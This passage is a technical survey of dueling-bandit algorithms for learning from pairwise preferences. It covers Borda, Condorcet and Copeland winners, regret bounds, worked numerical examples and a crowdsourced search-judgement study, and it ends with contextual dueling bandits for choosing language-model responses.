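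One of their simulations shows why. Three items receive grades from 1 to 4 with these probabilities:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Second item | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.588 |
| Third item | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.288 |

The first two items tie with each other, so their order depends on how often each beats the third. The first beats it with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.675. If the first two items' grades are known, the first is better exactly when the third gets a 2 more often than a 4. A learner must therefore keep grading the worst item to find out which of the other two is better.

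Thompson sampling does this too rarely because it shows whichever item has the highest Borda score in a random draw from its current posterior distribution, and the third item seldom does. If the third item gets several 4s early on, the learner may wrongly favour the second item for a long time, because it collects little further evidence about the third. Xu and colleagues proved that regret can then grow as a power of the number of rounds, rather than as a logarithm. Their proof treats the first two items' grade probabilities as known, but the simulation showed the same problem without that assumption.

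Their alternative, Borda-UCB, uses confidence bounds and shows poor items often enough to keep every item's estimate accurate. If the item with the highest upper bound is not among those graded most often, the algorithm grades every item outside that group. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In the simulation, however, it took many rounds to overtake Thompson sampling because its early exploration added a lot of regret.

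On two Microsoft web-search datasets, both methods had lower regret than older algorithms that explore first and then commit to one item. Thompson sampling did surprisingly well, and Xu and colleagues suspect that its worst case is rare in practice. Two datasets are too few to confirm this, but the results suggest that a method with a poor guarantee can be a reasonable choice when the number of rounds is limited.

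### Dueling-EXP3

The explore-then-commit strategy assumes that the item that looks best early on will remain best. Customers' tastes may change. Saha and colleagues therefore designed Dueling-EXP3, which works for any sequence of preference matrices fixed in advance. They compare its choices with the single item that has the highest total Borda score over all rounds. The algorithm adapts EXP3, a standard method for ordinary bandits with changing rewards. It works like this:

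1. Give each item i a probability q(i), starting at 1/K.
2. Draw two items independently from q and compare them.
3. If the first item, i, beats the second, j, add 1 / (K × q(i) × q(j)) to i's running total. Otherwise leave all the totals unchanged.
4. Make each item's new probability proportional to exp(η × its total), where η controls how quickly the algorithm learns.
5. Mix in a small share γ of uniform probability, so that no item's chance falls below γ/K. Return to step 2.

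The third step corrects for the uneven choice of items. The pair i and j comes up in this order with probability q(i) × q(j), and i then wins with probability p(i,j). The average amount added to i's total is therefore

Σ q(i) × q(j) × p(i,j) / (K × q(i) × q(j)) = Σ p(i,j) / K

with the sum running over all items j. This is i's Borda score with a tie against itself included. The algorithm can mostly draw good items and still estimate how each would do against uniformly drawn rivals.

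The correction makes the estimates noisy. Suppose there are 10 items, and the algorithm draws item i with probability 0.4 and item j with probability 0.01. A win for i over j then adds 25 to i's total, while a win over another item drawn with probability 0.4 adds only 0.625. To limit the noise, the algorithm must keep each item's probability of being drawn from becoming too small.

This is also why its regret grows faster than that of ordinary EXP3. Apart from a constant factor, the proof bounds the regret by the sum of three terms:

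γT + ln K / η + ηKT / γ

The first is the cost of the uniform draws, the second is the cost of learning slowly, and the third comes from noise. In ordinary EXP3, the estimate divides only by the probability of the arm pulled, so the noise term is about ηKT and does not require a large γ. In Dueling-EXP3, reducing γ makes the noise worse. The best balance gives a regret of at most

6 × (K ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

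which matches the lower bound apart from the constant and the logarithm. Allowing preferences to change therefore has almost no effect on the worst-case rate.

With 10 items and a million rounds, the recommended γ is about 0.028, and the regret bound is about 171,000. Comparing random pairs in every round would give a regret of about 200,000 on the hard matrix, so the guarantee is only slightly better than ignoring the results. The difference is much larger after a billion rounds, when the bound is 17 million and random pairs would give 200 million.

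### A winner that changes

Comparing a learner with the best single item can be too lenient. Suppose one item has a score of 0.8 in the first half of the rounds and 0.4 in the second, and another has the reverse. Each averages 0.6, so a learner that sticks to either has no regret by this standard, although it could have averaged 0.8 by switching. Dynamic regret instead compares each round's choices with the best item in that round.

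Suk and Agarwal derived the rate for dynamic Borda regret. If preferences go through L stable phases of equal length, a learner has to find the best item afresh in each one. Its regret is on the order of

L × K^(1/3) × (T/L)^(2/3) = L^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Eight phases therefore double the regret bound for a single phase. With 10 items and a million rounds, the bound for eight phases is about 43,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound, which required knowing the number of changes in advance, is about 127,000.

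Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves the new rate without knowing how often preferences change, and it ignores changes that hardly matter. A new phase begins only when every item has fallen short of the current winner by an average of at least (K/n)^(1/3) over some stretch of n rounds since the last phase began. With 10 items, this threshold is about 0.22 over 1,000 rounds and 0.05 over 100,000. If two nearly equal items keep changing places at the top, those changes don't start a new phase, because a learner can stay with either item.

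### Stable or changing preferences

A learner usually doesn't know whether preferences will change. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) proposes SA-MiDEX, which starts by assuming they won't. It first compares every pair in turn to establish a baseline. It then compares candidates with random rivals, drops those with clearly lower scores, and compares the last one left with itself. It also makes occasional random comparisons throughout. If any pair's results drift too far from the baseline, it switches permanently to a version of Dueling-EXP3.

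If preferences are stable, the regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T, and depends on 1/Δ². If preferences change, it grows at the usual K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) rate, plus a term on the order of K√T, with logarithmic factors in both cases. The bounds are within a factor of K of the best possible.

The baseline is a serious limitation for long lists. With 10 items and a million rounds, the published formula gives about 22,000 rounds of baseline comparisons, roughly as many as the simple explore-then-commit strategy uses for all its exploration. With 100 items it gives about 2.6 million, so the algorithm would run out of rounds before finishing this stage. Akash and colleagues suggest that assuming some structure in the preferences could reduce the number. The permanent switch is another drawback, because the learner keeps using the slower method even if preferences change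 once and then settle.

### Showing more than two items

A shop or search engine can show several items at once and see which one the customer picks. *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (Gajane, 2024) proves that this need not reduce regret. For any number of items per round, the lower bound is still on the order of K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and the MiDEX algorithm matches it up to a logarithmic factor. MiDEX fills the available places with copies of two items and proceeds much like Dueling-EXP3.

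The result depends on how customers choose. Gajane assumes that the probability of picking an item is the same as if someone drew two of the displayed items at random, compared them and reported the winner. Under this assumption, a larger display gives the learner no more information than a single comparison. It could be more useful if customers ranked everything they saw, or if the learner observed several comparisons per round. Akash and colleagues leave open how much an algorithm could gain from comparing more than two different items at once.

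### Predicting results from features

With many items, even the K^(1/3) factor becomes large. Wu and colleagues reduce it by using what the learner already knows about the items, such as the genre, director and actors of a film. A list of d numbers, φ(i,j), describes each pair, and the model is

p(i,j) = μ(φ(i,j) · θ)

Here μ is a known link function and θ is an unknown list of d weights. Once the learner has estimated θ, it can predict the result for any pair, including those it has never compared. The features describe pairs rather than single items, so the model can represent cycles.

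Their main algorithm, BETC-GLM, explores and then commits:

1. Compare randomly chosen pairs until the data are sufficient to estimate all the weights.
2. Calculate which pairs to compare next, and how often, so that the least certain prediction becomes as accurate as possible.
3. Make those comparisons and fit θ to all the results.
4. Predict every win probability, average the predictions into Borda scores, and compare the item with the highest score with itself from then on.

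The second step is a G-optimal design, a standard tool of experimental design. It can keep the error of every prediction to about ε with on the order of d/ε² comparisons, regardless of the number of items. The learner chooses all of these comparisons before seeing any of their results, so many people can judge pairs at the same time. But the learner must know T in advance to decide how long to explore.

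The regret is on the order of d^(2/3) × T^(2/3), or (d log K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) when the number of items is moderate. Wu and colleagues proved that the first rate is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors, when the number of items may grow exponentially with d. Their hard case again has good items that can be told apart only by comparing them with bad ones. Features can therefore reduce the effect of a long list, but regret still grows as T^(2/3).

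They also adapted Dueling-EXP3 to use features, for cases where θ can change every round. In simulations, both algorithms ran for a million rounds, with 50 runs per setting. In the first test, which used the hard case with 128 items and six feature weights plus a constant, both ended with lower regret than Dueling-EXP3 and a simple explore-then-commit method, neither of which used features. The regret of an ordinary confidence-bound algorithm with random rivals grew linearly, as the theory predicts. According to the upper bounds, features should reduce the regret of Dueling-EXP3 by a factor of about (K/d)^(1/3), or 2.6 in this test.

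The second test used 100 historical events that crowd workers had compared in pairs. The feature-based algorithms again did best, and the adapted Dueling-EXP3 did well even though it assumed the wrong link function. However, Wu and colleagues simulated all the comparisons from their model after fitting it to the workers' answers. The test therefore shows how the algorithms perform when features predict preferences correctly, not how well features predict real people's preferences.

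Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *GL-LowPopArt*, consider a more specific structure, in which each item has d features and a d × d table of weights determines how the features of two items interact. The table has low rank, which means that a few underlying patterns generate all its entries. Swapping the two items must reverse the result, so with 50 features, a table of unrestricted rank has 1,225 free entries. At the lowest possible rank, 97 numbers determine the table, which can still represent a cycle of three items.

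The algorithm makes a rough estimate of the table, uses it to choose which pairs to compare next, refines the estimate and then commits to the apparent Borda winner. This gives a better regret bound than treating the whole table as one long list of weights. The bound can also be lower when the Borda winner's results are nearly certain, unless other pairs are much harder to estimate. But regret still grows with T^(2/3), which Lee and colleagues believe is unavoidable.

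### When the extra cost disappears

The hard case cannot arise if each item has a hidden utility and only differences in utility affect the results. Two items that tie then have the same utility, so they do equally well against every rival. If one good item is better than another, comparing them directly will reveal it, so the learner doesn't have to compare them with bad items.

Wu and colleagues show that under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two items' Borda scores is at most a quarter of the gap between their utilities, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds ¼. An algorithm that keeps the total shortfall in utility low therefore also keeps Borda regret low. When utility is a weighted sum of d item features, an earlier algorithm achieves regret on the order of d√T over T rounds. With five features and a million rounds, that is about 5,000, compared with about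 29,000 for d^(2/3) × T^(2/3).

A consistent ranking is not enough to remove the extra regret. The hard matrix satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, with the best item first, the other good items next and the bad items last. But it violates the stochastic triangle inequality, which says that i's margin over k is at most i's margin over j plus j's margin over k. The best item's margin over a bad item is 0.4 + ε, which is more than the sum of its margin over another good item (zero) and that good item's margin over the bad one (0.4).

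If both conditions hold, the Borda gap between the best item and any other is at most twice the best item's margin over that item in a direct comparison. A learner can then separate the good items by comparing them with each other. Wu and colleagues doubt that real preferences satisfy both conditions. Small violations need not add much regret, though, because the extra regret arises only when direct comparisons between good items are much less informative than comparisons with poor ones.

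Saha and colleagues left open whether a learner can also achieve √(KT) regret when each item has a utility that changes arbitrarily from round to round. Earlier work had reached that rate, but only when the learner receives the difference between the two items' utilities as well as the winner.

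## Algorithms that look for a Condorcet winner

Borda regret can be high because a learner has to keep comparing good items with poor ones. A learner that looks for a Condorcet winner can drop an item once there is strong evidence that it loses to even one other item. Most comparisons are then between the few items that might still beat all the others.

In this matrix, A is the Condorcet winner, although B has the highest Borda score because it beats C and D nine times in ten:

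| | A | B | C | D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) argues for A because users prefer it to B, and points out that the Borda reduction already finds B.

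### Strong and weak regret

Regret now depends on the margin by which the Condorcet winner beats each item, which is the winner's probability of beating that item minus one half. In the example, A's margins are 0.1 over B, 0.1 over C and 0.2 over D. Under the usual definition, each round adds the average of the margins for the two items shown. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also define strong regret, which uses the larger margin, and weak regret, which uses the smaller. Comparing B with D adds 0.15 to average regret, 0.2 to strong regret and 0.1 to weak regret. Comparing A with D adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0, respectively.

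Weak regret suits a shop whose customers see two products and can take the better one. Average or strong regret is better when users get some of each item, as when a search engine mixes two lists of results. Some papers ignore the size of the margins and count the regret in each round as either zero or one. Strong regret is then zero only if both items are the Condorcet winner, and weak regret is zero if at least one is.

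Comparing the winner with itself adds no regret under any of these definitions, because its margin over itself is zero. But a learner that settles on the wrong item too early keeps adding regret and collects no data that could correct the mistake.

A learner judged only on weak regret doesn't face this problem, since it can keep the apparent winner in each pair and test rivals against it, adding no regret if that item is the true winner. *Winner Stays*, an algorithm from *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017), works this way. However long it runs, its expected weak regret stays within a bound of order K², or K log K if the items have a consistent order. A variant designed for strong regret can't test rivals without adding regret, and its regret grows with the logarithm of time.

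### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

The algorithm that Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues designed picks an item that could still be the winner and then the rival most likely to beat it. In round t it does the following:

1. For each pair, compute an upper bound on i's chance of beating j, u(i,j) = w(i,j)/n(i,j) + √(α ln t / n(i,j)). Here n(i,j) is the number of times the two have met, w(i,j) is the number of times i won, and α is a constant above one half. Pairs that have never met get a bound above 1.
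2. List the items whose upper bound is at least one half against every rival, and pick one of them at random as the candidate. If the list is empty, pick any item at random.
3. Pick as challenger the item with the highest upper bound against the candidate. The candidate's bound against itself is always one half.
4. Compare the two and record the result.

The bonus makes an item more likely to be chosen as the candidate, and then makes its rivals more likely to be chosen as its opponent. The candidate is compared with itself only when the upper bound on each rival's probability of beating it is below one half, which requires strong evidence that the candidate beats them all.

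Suppose that after 800 comparisons in the example, all results match the true probabilities exactly. With α at 0.51, the value Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments, the bounds in round 801 are:

| Pair | Comparisons | Won by first item | Upper bound for first item | Upper bound for second item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 350 | 210 | 0.699 | 0.499 |
| A and C | 300 | 180 | 0.707 | 0.507 |
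| A and D | 80 | 56 | 0.906 | 0.506 |
| B and C | 30 | 27 | 1.237 | 0.437 |
| B and D | 30 | 27 | 1.237 | 0.437 |
| C and D | 10 | 6 | 1.184 | 0.984 |

B is no longer a possible winner because its bound against A is below one half. C and D could still beat A, but 30 comparisons with B have ruled both out. A is the only candidate, and C is the challenger because it has the highest bound against A.

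Suppose A wins. C's bound falls to 0.505, so D is the challenger in round 802. If D then wins, its bound rises to 0.514, and the algorithm chooses D again in round 803. A lucky win therefore leads to more comparisons that can correct it. If the results return to their true averages, all three rivals' bounds will be below one half after about 50 more rounds, and the algorithm will start comparing A with itself.

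The bonus grows slowly with t, so B's bound returns to one half around round 956 and the algorithm checks B again. For its bound to stay below one half, a rival that loses to A by a margin of g must have been compared with A about α ln t / g² times. That is about 350 times each for B and C after 1,000 rounds, and about 700 after a million. Regret grows logarithmically because the number of these comparisons does.

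### Double Thompson Sampling

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, replace most of the upper bounds with random draws. The learner keeps a Beta distribution for each p(i,j), counting i's wins as successes and j's as failures. A round has four steps:

1. Count how many rivals each item could still beat, according to upper bounds like those above. Keep the items with the highest count.
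2. Draw a value for every pair from the current beliefs. Among the items kept, choose the one that beats the most rivals in this random matrix.
3. Draw new values for the chosen item's rivals, and set its value against itself to one half. Leave out any rival that clearly beats it, and choose the item with the highest value as its opponent.
4. Compare the two and update the belief about that pair.

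The two sets of draws are independent, so the second item chosen can be the same as the first. This happens when every rival's new draw is below one half, which is rare at first but common once the learner has good evidence. With the counts from round 801, Double Thompson Sampling would compare A with itself more than 99.9% of the time, while Relative Upper Confidence Bound would keep testing C and D.

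Wu and Liu describe a case in which one item beats every rival with probability 0.501, and a second item always beats every rival except the first. With random draws alone, the algorithm could keep choosing the second item for a long time, because when there are more than four items, it often beats the most rivals in the random matrix. The first step prevents this, because after enough comparisons between the two, the second item's upper bound against the first falls below one half and the algorithm drops it. Wu and Liu concede that the Borda winner may be the more appropriate target in such a case, which closely resembles the T-shirt example.

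Leaving out rivals that have already clearly beaten the chosen item also saves comparisons, because comparing them with it again would add regret but little information.

### Guarantees and the assumptions behind them

Relative Upper Confidence Bound assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. The other items may form cycles, and the learner doesn't need to know the number of rounds in advance. Earlier algorithms needed that number, and they explored too much if it was too high and had to start again if it was too low. According to *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), the regret of Relative Upper Confidence Bound is at most on the order of K log T, and no algorithm can improve on this order in general.

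Wu and Liu proved a bound of K² log T for Double Thompson Sampling, which they reduced to K log T + K² log log T when there is a Condorcet winner. Their proof assumes that no two items are exactly evenly matched. This matters because no number of comparisons can show which of two evenly matched items is better.

The regret guarantee for Beat the Mean, one of the earlier algorithms, depends heavily on how closely preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The algorithm requires a number γ that measures the departure from this assumption, and its regret bound contains γ to the seventh power. Zoghi and colleagues calculated a γ of 47.3 for 64 ranking methods in a search dataset, which would multiply the bound by more than 500 billion. Choosing a lower value could cause the algorithm to return the Borda winner instead of the Condorcet winner.

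They compared the algorithms on that dataset with simulated clicks, using sets of 16, 32 and 64 ranking methods and up to 4.5 million rounds. Relative Upper Confidence Bound had 5 to 10 times less regret than Condorcet SAVAGE, the best earlier algorithm, and reached higher accuracy in about a fifth of the time. More than 97% of the subsets of each size had a Condorcet winner, but few large subsets had the consistent order of all items that Beat the Mean requires.

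For a fixed gap, both Condorcet and Borda regret can grow logarithmically with time, but Borda regret rises faster as the gap shrinks. A learner needs on the order of 1/g² comparisons to confirm that the Condorcet winner beats a rival by a margin of g. Each comparison adds only g/2 to average regret, so the total is on the order of 1/g per rival. Borda regret scales with 1/g² because comparisons with poor items each add much more than g.

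The saving disappears if the Condorcet winner's margins are tiny. In the T-shirt example, it beats each of nine rivals with probability 0.51. By the calculation above, Relative Upper Confidence Bound would use roughly 630,000 of its first million rounds to compare it with those rivals. Finding the Borda winner takes far fewer comparisons. Each of the 630,000 rounds adds only 0.005 to Condorcet regret, but together they would be expensive for anyone who pays annotators.

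### When preferences form a cycle

In the cycle of X, Y and Z, each item loses to another, so with enough data Relative Upper Confidence Bound rules out all three as Condorcet winners. In every later round, it picks one of them at random and compares it with the item that beats it. An algorithm that looks for the Borda winner would settle on Y.

*Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) describes a related failure in an algorithm whose regret is optimal when a Condorcet winner exists. The algorithm looks for evidence that each item loses to some rival, which is enough to show that the item isn't the Condorcet winner. Finding the item that beats the most rivals also requires knowing how many rivals each item loses to.

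In later work on Copeland winners, Zoghi and colleagues measure regret by the share of rivals that an item beats. Their Copeland Confidence Bound algorithm picks an item that could still beat the most rivals, then an opponent that might beat it. It prefers opponents that have clearly beaten the item before. If the best items lose to two rivals each, three clear losses rule an item out, so the algorithm keeps a short list of such opponents and ignores the rest. Its regret is on the order of K² + K log T when few items share first place and each loses to few rivals.

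The K² term can dominate in practice. Zoghi and colleagues mention that the search engine Bing ran 200 experiments at once. With 200 items, K log T would become comparable to K² only after more rounds than there have been nanoseconds since the universe began. Their second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits, removes the K² term. It draws a random rival for an item, compares the two until it is clear which is better, and treats the outcome as a single result in an ordinary bandit problem. Its regret is on the order of K log K × log T.

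This approach resembles the Borda reduction, except that each result may take thousands of comparisons when a pair is close. The algorithm can waste comparisons on two nearly equal items that have no chance of winning. Copeland Confidence Bound avoids this, so it tends to do better on short lists. The guarantees for both algorithms assume that no pair is exactly even. Double Thompson Sampling also works for Copeland winners, because its first two steps count the rivals that each item beats.

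An algorithm whose guarantee requires a Condorcet winner may still do well when there isn't one. *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (2021) tested several algorithms on a search dataset with no Condorcet winner and two Copeland winners, each of which beat 30 rivals. Double Thompson Sampling was the only one designed for such data, but MergeDTS had the lowest regret. MergeDTS uses similar random draws within small batches of items and merges the batches as it eliminates losers. The result comes from one fairly easy dataset, so it doesn't show that the Condorcet assumption is safe to ignore.

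Finding a von Neumann winner requires a different approach because the winner may be a mixture of items. Dudík and colleagues use sparring, in which two copies of a bandit algorithm each choose an item and the copy whose item wins receives the reward. In the cycle, if one copy chooses X too often, the other gets more reward by choosing Z, which beats X. The first copy then gets more reward by choosing Y, which beats Z. Over time, the copies' average choices approach the von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues measure regret by how often the best single alternative would have beaten the items shown, so a learner that keeps mixing X, Y and Z in the right proportions has almost no regret.

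*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) reports a known regret bound on the order of √(sT) over T rounds when the von Neumann winner is unique and mixes s items. For s = 3 and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,700, ignoring constants and lower-order terms. It grows much faster than a logarithm, but it applies where a Condorcet algorithm has no guarantee.

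### How many comparisons identification needs

When only sample complexity matters, the obvious way to find the Condorcet winner is to show that one item beats each rival, which takes on the order of

ln(1/δ) × Σ 1 / g(i)²

comparisons, where g(i) is the winner's margin over item i and δ is the accepted chance of error. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, proved that a learner can often do better by comparing other items with each other.

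In the four-item example, the sum is 100 + 100 + 25 = 225. But B beats C and D by a margin of 0.4, so ruling out each takes only 1/0.4², or about 6, units. Adding the 100 needed to show that A beats B brings the total to about 113. This leaves A as the only possible Condorcet winner, although the learner hasn't shown that A beats C or D. The lower total is enough only if the learner knows that a Condorcet winner exists.

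The learner must also find opponents that make elimination easy. If s of the K items beat a given item by at least g, finding and recognising one of them takes on the order of K / (s × g²) comparisons. A learner can look for the strongest opponent, which may take a long search but makes the loss quick to confirm, or accept a weaker one that is easier to find. Saad and colleagues' algorithm makes this trade-off automatically. In each stage it looks for a strong opponent for every remaining item, combines the result with a measure of how the item does against the other survivors, and drops the lowest-scoring eighth. If the evidence at the end is too weak, it starts again with twice the budget.

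Ruling out rivals by comparing them with each other can take far fewer comparisons than confirming that the winner beats each one. Suppose the winner beats each of 101 rivals with probability 0.51, and each rival loses to 50 of the others with probability 0.7. Ignoring constants and logarithms, confirming the winner's victories takes about a million comparisons, while ruling out the rivals through each other takes about 5,000. Saad and colleagues proved that their method is close to optimal for both small and large lists. If the winner is every item's strongest opponent, as under strong stochastic transitivity, comparing the other items with each other does not reduce the number of comparisons needed.

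In simulations with 100 to 900 items, the number of comparisons grew more slowly for the researchers' algorithm than for two earlier ones. The data suited this algorithm because many items lost heavily to rivals other than the winner. The researchers also replaced the conservative constants in all three methods with fixed practical values.

### Identifying the winner while keeping regret low

In an ordinary bandit, finding the best arm before exploiting it is less efficient than mixing exploration and exploitation. A dueling bandit can show the apparent winner in one position and explore with the other. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) uses a single identification method for three goals.

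The method starts with any item as champion, then holds knockout tournaments among groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on new items. The champion plays the winner of each tournament. Every match continues until the evidence is strong enough to decide it. Cycles among the other items are not a problem, because the Condorcet winner should win every match it plays. Larger tournaments receive a larger share of the permitted error, which keeps the expected number of comparisons proportional to K for fixed gaps.

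Once the learner has a champion, it stops if its goal is to identify the winner. To keep weak regret low, it continues to compare the champion with challengers, so its total regret stays on the order of K. To keep strong regret low, it compares the champion with itself, and occasionally holds a new tournament if it doesn't know how long it will run. This gives regret on the order of K log T.

The weakness is that a match between two nearly equal items can last a long time, even if neither can win overall. When Wang and Ding held the winner's smallest margin at 0.30 and halved the smallest margin between any two items, the average number of comparisons rose by a factor of about 4.6. When the smallest margin between any two items was 0.05 or less, two of their regret-minimising versions did not finish the first identification within a million rounds. Someone who knows a lower limit on the winner's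 margins can solve this by capping the length of each match.

On a 256-item test with larger margins, the version given the number of rounds in advance had lower strong regret than every earlier algorithm it was compared with. The version without this information did worse than two of them, partly because it discarded its old results at the start of each new tournament.

### Repeatable and conservative choices

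Two runs of the same algorithm can choose very different pairs, because a few early judgements that favour another item can change which pairs it chooses afterwards. This is especially likely with low-regret algorithms, since they mostly compare good items that are nearly even. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires two runs with the same random seed but different judgements to select exactly the same pairs with probability at least 1 − ρ.

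These algorithms round estimated scores to a grid that both runs share, so small differences in the judgements rarely change which item an algorithm drops. Each score is an item's average result against the remaining items. Like Borda scores, these scores can rank the Condorcet winner below another item, so the more general version removes only the lowest-scoring item each time.

Under strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality, the regret bound contains a factor of K²/ρ². With K = 10 items and a 10% chance of different choices (ρ = 0.1), that factor is 10,000. If the best item's margins are all 0.1, the bound is about 900,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, so it is useful only after millions of rounds. With weaker transitivity, the factor rises to K⁴/ρ² or more. In experiments, ordinary algorithms made different choices early on, while the replicable ones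 repeated their choices about as often as intended.

A company may be more worried about showing users two poor items. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) assumes that the company already has a trusted baseline and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. An item's score is its chance of beating the best item available. At every round, the scores of the better item in each pair shown so far must add up to at least a chosen fraction of the baseline's total.

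Suppose the baseline scores 0.4 and the company requires 90% of the baseline's total. If the better item in an exploratory pair scores 0.3, the pair uses 0.06 of the allowance. A pair that includes the baseline adds at least 0.04 to it. The learner can therefore show two such exploratory pairs for every three pairs with the baseline.

When the allowance runs out, the algorithm compares the baseline with an item likely to make the comparison informative. This is safe because only the better item counts. An ordinary conservative bandit would return to the baseline, which here would mean comparing it with itself. That would also be safe but would provide no information. If utility is a weighted sum of item features, the extra regret from the constraint doesn't grow with time. In simulations, the algorithm met the constraint in every round, while its unconstrained version broke it early in nearly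 all settings.

### Finding the best search results with human judges

Most tests of these algorithms simulate clicks or judgements. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, wanted to pay people to find the best passages of text for a search query. They set three requirements:

- The number of comparisons should grow roughly in proportion to the number of passages.
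- The algorithm should cope with pairs that are equal or nearly so.
- It should need few judgements overall and few for any one pair, since each repeat requires another person.

The first simulations tested four algorithms on 100 items, with a limit of 1,000 comparisons. In one test, the items had a strict order, and the better item in each pair won with probability 0.75. In the other, two equal items each beat any of the other 98 with probability 0.75, and those 98 were equal to each other. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs per test. Its last column comes from the first test.

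| Algorithm | Best item found, strict order | At least one of two best found | Most judgements needed for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 12% | 72% | 4–24 |
| MergeDTS | 11% | 64% | 31–93 |
| Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits | 14% | 77% | 2–5 |
| Borda pruning | 50% | 76% | 2–5 |
| Borda pruning, extra final round | 51% | 81% | 3–6 |

Borda pruning, a method by Clarke and colleagues with no formal guarantee, also needed only about 600 to 780 comparisons. It often returned several items tied for first place, and a tie counted as a success if it included the best item. The extra round reduced such ties from about half of the runs to 29% in the strict-order test.

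The budget was too small for the other algorithms' guarantees to help. With a margin of 0.25, Relative Upper Confidence Bound would need about 56 comparisons between the best item and each of the 99 others, or more than 5,500 in total. The results show how the algorithms perform with about ten comparisons per item and don't contradict the theory for longer runs.

Yan and colleagues chose Borda pruning for the real judgements. It pairs each passage with seven others at random and keeps the passages that win at least half of their comparisons. When nine or fewer remain, it compares every pair. Dropping poor passages changes which opponents the remaining ones face, but the team assumed strong stochastic transitivity, under which the best item has the highest average score in any pool. Pruning also makes that item easier to recognise by widening the gaps between scores. In the strict-order simulation,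 neighbouring Borda scores are 0.005 apart with 100 items and 0.1 apart with six.

The passages came from systems entered in a 2021 evaluation by TREC, a long-running series of search competitions. The team collected 10,697 usable judgements for 50 queries from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The judgements cost $3,830 in total, or just under 36 cents each. Pools contained between 5 and 130 passages. Judging every pair in the largest pool once would have taken 8,385 comparisons, but pruning would take about 900 if it removed half the passages each time.

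The data also showed how the method handled equal items, because some passages appeared more than once, which the team noticed only afterwards. In the ten queries with pruning where the top passage had an identical copy, 9 of the 12 copies also reached the top five. Pruning had eliminated at least two of the other three, although they were as good as the winner.

First place was uncertain, since a repeat of the final round had a best passage in common with the original for only 22 of the 50 queries. Combining the two rounds reduced the number of passages tied for best from 75 to 66. The team then ranked the 63 competing systems by how high they placed these passages. This ranking closely matched one based on all the preference judgements, with a Kendall's τ above 0.8, where 1 means identical orders. Using labels from MS MARCO, an existing search dataset, gave a τ of about 0.5 or less. The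 closer match is partly expected, because the best passages came from the same judgements as the ranking they were tested against.

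## Choosing prompts and responses with a contextual Borda function

Yan and colleagues bought judgements for only 50 search queries, about 214 per query, because each query had its own pool of passages and needed its own contest. A chatbot may receive millions of different prompts, so its developers cannot hold a contest for each one. They also cannot list every possible response to a single prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10^47 sequences of ten, and most responses a language model writes will appear in at most one comparison. A preference matrix for one prompt would therefore stay almost empty, and its few entries would provide no information about the next prompt.

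A shared reward function lets a learner use one comparison to predict others. It gives response a to prompt x a reward r(x,a), which takes the place of the hidden utility in the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a beats b is then

σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy and length. If people keep choosing the shorter of two equally accurate answers about cooking, the learner lowers its weight on length, which also changes its predictions for prompts about law. It has one weight to estimate per feature, however many prompts and responses there are. This can go wrong if people want short recipes but detailed legal advice. A separate feature for the length of legal answers would solve that problem, but it adds another weight to estimate.

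### Contextual dueling bandits

In a contextual dueling bandit, each round starts with a context, such as a search query and some facts about the user. The learner sees the context, picks two items and observes which one wins. It aims to learn a good policy, which is a rule that picks an item for every context. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) applies this to language models, with prompts as contexts and responses as items.

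Dudík and colleagues point out that running an ordinary dueling bandit with each policy as an item would give regret that grows at least in proportion to the number of policies. Their sparring method, which runs two copies of a contextual bandit algorithm against each other, has regret on the order of √(KT log N) for K items, T rounds and N policies. With ten items, a million rounds and a million policies, that is about 11,800. But the method needs time and memory in proportion to N, which is impractical for a large set of policies.

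*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) gives a method that avoids this problem if the learner has an efficient way to fit predictions to data. It learns a function that predicts the whole preference matrix from the context. Its regret is also on the order of √(KT log N), where N is now the number of candidate functions. The method doesn't assume a reward function, so preferences may form cycles, but it does assume that one of the candidates is correct. The bound still grows with K, which is a problem when each prompt has very many possible responses.

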